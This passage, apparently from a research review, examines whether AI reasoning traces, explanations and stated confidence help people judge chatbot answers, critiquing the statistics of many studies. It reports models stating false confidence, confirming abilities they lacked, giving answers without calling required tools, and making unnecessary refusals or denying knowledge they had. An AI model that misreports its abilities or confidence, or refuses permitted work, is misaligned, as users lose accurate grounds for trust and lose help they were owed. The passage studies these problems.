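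| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer, and the most when they saw only an argument for it. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

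The paper's figures don't support the second half of this conclusion very well. Full traces and two-sided explanations produced the same accuracy, 60.4%. Compared with showing the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, which was two points higher by the derived figures and slightly lower by the reported ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a simple measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 21 points with either traces or two-sided explanations and 6 to 8 points with the answer alone.

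The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and lower with every kind of explanation, including traces at 41.9% and two-sided explanations at 40.9%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The groups were also too small to rank the displays with confidence. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the seven-point difference between the two-sided group and the answer-only group amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

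If the results hold up in a larger study, the better display will depend on which mistake does more harm. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine may prefer arguments on both sides, because accepting a wrong answer could be dangerous, while rejecting a right one may only mean a call to a pharmacist. Traces would be better for someone who is harmed more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

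In the paper's example of a two-sided explanation, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluates a definite integral as $\pi^2/4 - 2$. The argument for the answer gives the main steps of the solution. The argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong, without showing that the solution contains any of them. A careful reader could notice that these objections are only hypothetical and take this as a mild sign that the answer is right, but a less careful reader might just see two arguments of equal length.

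A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both arguments after the answer existed. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system, the arguments could improve people's decisions without faithfully showing how the answer was reached.

### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

Some studies test whether people can find errors in the reasoning itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to the same problems in six formats, including a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

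Participants located 95.5% of the errors in plain steps and 90.5% of those in lists of smaller problems, but only 57.1% of those in plans. Plans were still the most popular format, with 13 of 50 votes, while plain steps and lists of smaller problems got 11 each. Participants also wrongly reported errors in 20.8% of the correct lists and 19.2% of the correct plans, compared with 7.7% of the correct solutions in plain steps.

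Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match the formats that help them most. The low score for plans supports this and fits the earlier evidence that ratings of clarity are a poor guide to understanding. The false alarms are much weaker evidence. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the percentages amount to about five false alarms for the lists and two for the plain steps. The vote was also close, and plain steps were not unpopular.

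The high detection rates don't show that people can spot a model's own mistakes this well. Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted errors into the solutions. Participants knew they were looking for a mistake, and each altered solution had about four steps and exactly one mistake. A model that gets a problem wrong on its own may make several connected mistakes, or reason correctly from a false assumption.

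Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, measured how flawed reasoning affects people's decisions. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either correct or deliberately flawed. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer shown is "no", which is correct. The flawed reasoning starts with the false claim that Miami is in California, followed by the fact that the city is on the Atlantic and the conclusion that it isn't on the West Coast.

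Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, so they evidently noticed some of the flaws. But when the answer was right, as in the Miami example, noticing the flaw made them more likely to reject it. That is underreliance by the definition in the first section, though it is hard to call unreasonable, since a person who doesn't know where Miami is has good reason to doubt a chatbot that puts it in California.

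Sun and colleagues also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers paired these sentences equally with correct and flawed reasoning, so participants could not use them to tell which reasoning was sound. Even so, acceptance differed more between certainty and doubt (12 points) than between correct and flawed reasoning (8 points).

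Many participants reported reading the reasoning to check the model's logic and decide how far to trust it. Their decisions partly support this account. They responded to flaws in the reasoning, but also to a confident tone.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

People often have information that a chatbot lacks, such as a symptom they forgot to mention or a promise their landlord made on the phone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people use such information less.

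The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each applicant, they predicted whether the company would hire the person, then saw the recommendation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned money for correct predictions at both stages. The true outcomes came from a formula based on scores from 1 to 5 for education ($E$), experience ($X$) and personality fit ($F$). If $p$ is the probability that the company hires an applicant and $b$ is a constant, then

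$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + E + 1.2X + 1.5F$$

Personality fit had the largest weight. One extra point on it multiplied the odds of being hired by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The model never received this score. Participants didn't see it in the first 20 rounds, but they did in the last 20, when the researchers told them the model still lacked it. Some participants saw none of the model's reasoning, while others saw a brief or an extensive version.

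In the last 20 rounds, participants agreed with the model 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The personality score made participants' decisions more accurate by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led participants to rely less on what only they knew.

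The rise in agreement is good evidence that showing the reasoning made people defer more to a model they knew was missing the most important fact. The smaller improvement is harder to interpret because it is measured from the first 20 rounds to the last 20. In the first 20, when participants and the model had the same information, showing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate. This higher starting point would reduce the measured improvement even if people who saw the reasoning did as well as the others in the last 20 rounds, so it may explain some of the two- to three-point difference.

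Both halves of the experiment are consistent with reasoning simply making people follow the model more, which helps them when the model is the better judge and hurts them when they are the better judges. Ideally, seeing the reasoning would have made participants rely on the model less once they had the extra score. Their agreement with the model did fall, but by only about 9 points with reasoning, compared with 11.5 points without it.

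### Who benefits from reasoning

In Palod and colleagues' study, the effect of a trace seemed to depend on how well the participant knew the material. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem correctly judged whether the answer was right 46.7% of the time when they saw only the answer, which is slightly worse than guessing. That rose to 58.9% with a full trace and 57.0% with a summary. Participants who said they knew the solution immediately judged correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 79.2% with a summary, but only 63.6% with a full trace.

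These subgroups are small, and participants placed themselves in them, so the figures are only suggestive. But the pattern makes sense, because people who know the answer only have to compare it with the model's, and a long argument can only confuse them or lead them to abandon it. Those who can't solve the problem must rely on the text alone.

It is less obvious how a trace could help someone who can't solve the problem, but another of Palod and colleagues' results may offer a clue. After each decision, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's figures for accuracy and false trust imply that about 45% of the answers with a "helpful" trace were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with an "unhelpful" one.

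A trace that didn't seem to make sense was a weak sign of a wrong answer, and participants reacted to it far more strongly than was justified. They were asked about the trace after making their decision, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Wrong answers may also have come with longer or more hesitant traces, which people could notice without following the mathematics. If so, a summary that leaves out the hesitation would remove a useful clue. People found the raw traces less helpful than any other display, much as Bhambri and colleagues found that people rated them hardest to follow, but a display that is more pleasant to read may lose some signs of a wrong answer.

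Palod and colleagues recruited only people who had studied some science and mathematics at school, because people with no background would probably find every explanation equally hard to follow. The benefit for people who couldn't solve a problem may therefore not extend to people who don't understand the subject at all, such as someone with no legal training reading a chatbot's reasoning about a lease.

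The kind of problem matters too, because readers can test some claims against what they already know or can easily work out. One rough division reveals the contradiction about Brazil's population, and most American adults know that Miami isn't in California. In the logic problems that Fernandes and colleagues used, however, readers had to redo the reasoning to test a step. This may explain why visible flaws lowered acceptance in some studies while a summary made no difference to scores in the Fernandes study.

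People can make checking easier by forming their own answer before they read the model's. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described doing this. One participant said that when they disagreed with the model, they compared its reasoning with their own and kept their answer unless the model's persuaded them. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the model, compared with 28% of the summary group.

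Fernandes and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask users for their own ideas before showing any reasoning, which may be worthwhile but is unlikely to be enough. Chen and colleagues made every participant commit to a decision before seeing the model's recommendation, and the reasoning still made participants more likely to end up agreeing with the model.

People also cannot easily tell whether they are checking carefully. Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Participants with higher scores overestimated their results slightly more (correlation 0.18). People who consider themselves careful users may just be more confident.

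Fok and Weld, cited by Lim and colleagues, argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the source links let people do this more directly than the explanations did. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, participants who clicked on one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source.

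## How a model's confidence is turned into words

Readers who are shown a model's reasoning and source links still have to check the answer themselves, and many do little checking. A trustworthy statement of how likely the answer is to be right would reduce that work. To provide one, a developer first has to estimate the model's confidence, and the three usual methods can give very different results.

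### Three estimates for one answer

One method uses the token probabilities from which the model generates its text. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probability of each option letter as the next token and rescale these so that they add up to one. The confidence in option A is then

$$c_{\text{token}}(A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

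If the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each, with the rest going to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

Word probabilities work less well as a measure of confidence when the model writes a free-form answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them. Probable words can also form a false sentence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows."

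Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer comes back. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer and $\hat{Y}_1, \ldots, \hat{Y}_M$ are the repeats, then

$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\right]$$

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", is called verbalized confidence. The model generates it token by token like any other text, so it may not match the other two estimates.

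In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His real birthday is in autumn. If 3 July is treated as the model's answer and the other two dates as repeats, agreement between the answer and the repeats is zero.

Suppose a reasoning model gets this question and its trace ends with the guess 3 July. The token probability of the final answer might be 99%, because the model only has to repeat a date it has just written. If three of ten fresh runs also end with 3 July, agreement is 30%. When asked how sure it is, the model might write "85%". These figures are invented, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a trace mentions an answer, the token probabilities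 that follow are heavily biased toward it.

An answer can be false even when all three methods show high confidence. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every run, with a high token probability and a high stated figure. Ordinary users also rarely have all three estimates to compare. Many companies don't release token probabilities, and repeated runs take time and money, so users mostly have to rely on the model's wording.

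### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the token probabilities of Anthropic's larger models matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. For free-form answers, the researchers put the model's own answer back into a prompt, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the estimate that the answer was right. This separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and worked better when the prompt also contained several of the model's other attempts at the question.

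*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes training GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could carry a low label, because the model got most two-digit multiplications wrong. After training it on addition and subtraction, the researchers tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. On these questions, its stated confidence had a better (lower) Brier score than its token probabilities, 0.220 against 0.374. But the model was too cautious, because it got far more of these questions right than the training questions.

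Without such training, the results were worse. Xiong and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4, to state their confidence. Most of the answers fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and on a set of school arithmetic problems the models' accuracy was well below their stated confidence. The confidence that small models state can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

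### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{p}_b - a_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average confidence in the band and $a_b$ is the share of its answers that are right.

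In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers dropped 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or they were badly stated.

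| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 points |

Multiplying each gap by its number of problems, adding the results and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of about 0.51. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%.

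The forecasts still helped distinguish the problems the model solved from those it didn't. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the numbers to decide which problems to try first, but not as literal probabilities. The ECE doesn't show how well the forecasts rank problems, because it measures only calibration.

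Khaitan and colleagues listed only problems where the model rated its chances at 50% or more. This favoured problems that the model had overrated, which partly explains the size of the error. The problems were also open conjectures, which few users ask a model to prove.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on more ordinary material, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers asked models to predict when a person of a given age and sex would die, and to estimate the chance that the prediction was within a certain number of years of the actual death. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of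 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, and people show it too. Users therefore can't correct for a model's overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount. A stated confidence of 85% may be too low for a well-known fact and much too high for an obscure one. Models that reason before answering did better on the lifespan questions. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models. All eleven models have newer successors.

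*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests fifteen models, some from 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions have answers that no model could reasonably know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

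The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so scoring worse than the random guesser doesn't by itself show poor calibration. The perfectly calibrated user in the first section, who was 60% confident in every answer, scored 0.24, which is also worse than the random guesser. But a perfectly calibrated model can't score worse than 0.25 on average, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. Nearly all its stated figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Users of the best and worst models on this test would need to interpret a stated "90%" quite differently, and newer models did not always do better.

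Terranova and colleagues compared the methods of estimating confidence in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement across samples, hedging words, and stated numbers. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Michael and colleagues instead found stated numbers slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for three of their models. Their models had reasoned before answering, which distorts token probabilities, so the two results don't really conflict. If Terranova and colleagues are right, some of the information about uncertainty inside the model doesn't reach the user.

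### Why models sound surer than they should

Part of the loss probably comes from training on people's preferences. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put exam questions to nine models from 2023. The models rarely expressed doubt unless the prompt asked for it. Only 53% of the answers they gave with certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged answers. Random guessing would have given 25%.

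In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions with it expressed certainty more often. In preference training, people choose between pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores the main model's output. Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

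The reward model favoured plain statements, not emphatic ones, and penalized doubt. The human choices it was trained on showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected responses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty. The human data alone can't establish this, because raters may have rejected hedged answers for being worse answers. The reward model's scores are better evidence, since they were given to openings that contained no answer. The effect on users could be considerable, because people in the same study relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

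Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

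A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, guessing has an expected score of

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\lambda$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. To set a threshold $t$, an examiner uses a penalty of $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, which is three points for a threshold of 75% and nine for 90%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two for the 75% threshold, but that corresponds to about 67%. They want existing tests to state the threshold in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

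The same arithmetic applies when developers use right-or-wrong scores as a training reward, which is standard for reasoning models. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such rewards encourage guessing under uncertainty. This explains why a model gives an answer at all, but it explains less about how the model words the answer, since "probably C" and "C" can earn the same point on a multiple-choice test. The raters' dislike of hedging may explain why the model leaves out the "probably".

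Developers also have a reason not to make models abstain much more often. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and tells its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as published methods typically do. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. A company whose chatbot declined to answer that often would probably lose users to a competitor whose chatbot guessed.

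### Training the words to match

A model can also give the answer and say how doubtful it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write both an answer and a confidence $q$, and score both. One reward of this kind is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

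$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is right. It also increases with $p$, so the model does best to choose its most likely answer. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence earns −0.27 on average, while stating 30% earns 0.09. The model is therefore still rewarded for guessing if it states its confidence accurately.

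Few people want a percentage after every sentence of a long reply, so a model can instead express its confidence in words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Linguistic calibration means matching this wording to the model's accuracy, so that readers who take it at face value end up with the right degree of confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) presents a training method based on what readers conclude. After reading a passage, a reader gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and the training favours passages that lead to well-calibrated probabilities.

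Collecting enough human forecasts would have been expensive, so the researchers trained the model with simulated readers. They then confirmed with human readers that its passages made forecasts better calibrated, with accuracy similar to or better than that of models trained to be factual. The human test is important because Hong and Roth's experiment showed that simulated readers can be poor substitutes for people. The improvement also carried over to scientific questions quite different from those used in training.

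Yona and colleagues set a more modest goal, which they call faithful uncertainty. The wording should match how consistently the model gives an answer, so "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably say the same if asked again. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model this way, using examples whose hedges reflect agreement across samples. Developers can do this without knowing which answers are true, so it is practical for many kinds of question. However, the model would confidently state any misconception that it repeats every time. Most users would take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is likely to be true, so a product would have to explain that it refers to consistency.

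### Claims about abilities, dates and tools

Chatbots also state more general limits, such as having no information after a certain date or being unable to open a link or do a task. These statements can come from text about chatbots in the training data, from examples that taught the model when to decline, or from instructions that the product adds to the model's input, such as a list of available tools. Of these sources, only the instructions describe the current product, and only if the company keeps them up to date.

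A model can be wrong about its own limits, including its knowledge cut-off. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events to find where their knowledge became unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cut-off as September 2021, but OpenAI lists it as July 2024, and the test placed it at September 2023. Earlier OpenAI chatbots had a cut-off of September 2021 and often mentioned it, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from copies of their replies.

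The cut-off date a developer reports can also be misleading. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cut-off for a given source, such as Wikipedia, can differ greatly from the reported one, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old copies. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that knowledge can also extend a few months past the official date. A user asking about a recent change in the law therefore can't rely on the reported date to tell whether the model has seen it.

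Models' claims about their tools are unreliable too. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), some assistants confirmed that they had abilities they lacked. A correct result doesn't prove that a model used the required tool, either. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), researchers removed tools that a task needed, and models often carried on and sometimes produced the right output anyway. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorized the solution.

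Predictions of success are more informative, though too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of completing programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. In another test, models could accept or decline each task in a series, half of which they could do. They gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the tasks, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, so a progress report midway through a job may be less reliable than an estimate at the start.

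When a model responds "I can't do that", the refusal may only reflect a habit from training, though it sounds more trustworthy than a boast because it seems to go against the model's interest. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites work in which further training reduced unnecessary refusals without weakening safety, which suggests that the model could already have complied. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered "lignite" when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but when researchers asked whether it knew the answer to that question, it answered that it didn't. In another example, it answered that it didn't know when asked a question directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

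A model's "I can't" is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model writes it more often about things it can't do than about things it can. Fluent, consistent wording isn't enough to show this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves in very stable terms, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well as the model that wrote them. The descriptions seem to be mostly general beliefs about chatbots, written in the first person.

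There is some evidence that models have real self-knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that large enough models, when asked to list everything they had learned about a topic, tended to recall the right amount rather than stopping early or inventing more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict which questions they could answer. A model's predictions were somewhat more accurate for itself than for another model of similar ability. The difference was small, so much of what the models had learned was probably which questions are hard for any model.

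None of this helps a user tell whether a particular "I can't" is true. Asking the model to try is often the quickest test, provided the user can recognize a failure. For tools, *User Misconceptions* recommends telling users what an assistant can do outside the chat. The software around the model can check whether a search tool is connected and display the result, so users don't have to rely on the model's account.

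## What users make of expressed uncertainty

An estimate of how likely an answer is to be right helps people only if it changes what they believe about the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of a model's estimate reaches its readers. The study compared the models' confidence in their answers, estimated from token probabilities, with the confidence of people who saw only the models' text.

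### What default explanations convey

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice questions each, drawn from ten MMLU subjects, and GPT-4o mini on 336 short trivia questions. Each model explained its answers in its usual style. Then 122 people each saw 40 questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

In the table, calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE), so lower is better. Discrimination runs from 0.5 (none) to 1 (perfect). The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment.

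| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
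| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap (here the difference between the two calibration errors) was large for the two models that answered multiple-choice questions, mostly because people were overconfident. It was small for the trivia questions. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people had more confidence in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

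Some of the measured overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly over the levels of model confidence, so hard questions were much more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A participant who expected the chatbot's normal success rate would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM 2 did about equally well on the chosen questions (50%) and the full set (51%), and people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2. It also doesn't explain why people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at telling them apart.

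### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation. Each version began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was long, short or only that opening sentence. Another 179 people each saw 40 questions, with one version per question.

People's confidence closely followed the wording for all three models. It was also higher with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than with short ones, and lowest with the bare sentence. But people were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (0.54) than with the bare sentence (0.57).

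The researchers had assigned the wordings without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they applied a rule afterwards and discarded every rating that broke it. With $p$ as the model's confidence and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ as two thresholds, the rule is

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{not sure} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

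For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 65% and 75%. In the ratings that remained, the discrimination gap shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. The calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. On the trivia questions, people ended up better calibrated than the model, which was somewhat underconfident.

These figures probably look a little better than they should, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, both still better than for the default explanations. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording tracked its confidence, so participants had no chance to learn that "not sure" was informative.

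The different wordings also came with different arguments. For the "not sure" versions, the prompt asked the model to explain why it wasn't sure. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short "not sure" version first doubted the correct answer, A, and then gave D as the correct answer. Readers may have reacted to weaker arguments as well as to the opening words. But in a third experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and matching the wording to the model's confidence improved discrimination about as much as before.

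Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't change this, since someone who learns that option C is doubtful still doesn't know whether A, B or D is right. Expressed doubt should be more useful to people who can look up the answer.

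### Doubt about medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to expressed uncertainty. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw responses from a fictional "AI system A", which was right on four of the questions. The researchers took these responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and varied only the opening words. One group saw no expressions of doubt. In the second group, half of the responses began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which responses expressed doubt at random, so doubt did not indicate whether a response was wrong.

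| Participants saw | Agreed with system | Answered correctly | Willing to use system (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responses without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt in half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt in half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No responses | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, users agreed with it less and their accuracy rose by about nine points. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who never saw the system were the most accurate, but this is little evidence about real products, because the system in the study was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than guessing.

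Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of the wording matters, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they compared the two wordings directly, the only significant difference was in people's willingness to use the system. They also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which separates the responses that express doubt from those that don't. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

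| | System right, no doubt | System right, doubt | System wrong, no doubt | System wrong, doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-person wording | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal wording | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal doubt had a larger effect than first-person doubt on the response it introduced, and that effect was sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. First-person doubt seems to have made people more careful throughout. Even when the system was wrong and expressed no doubt, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. With either wording, participants still did worse than those without the system, who were right 64.7% of the time on the same four questions.

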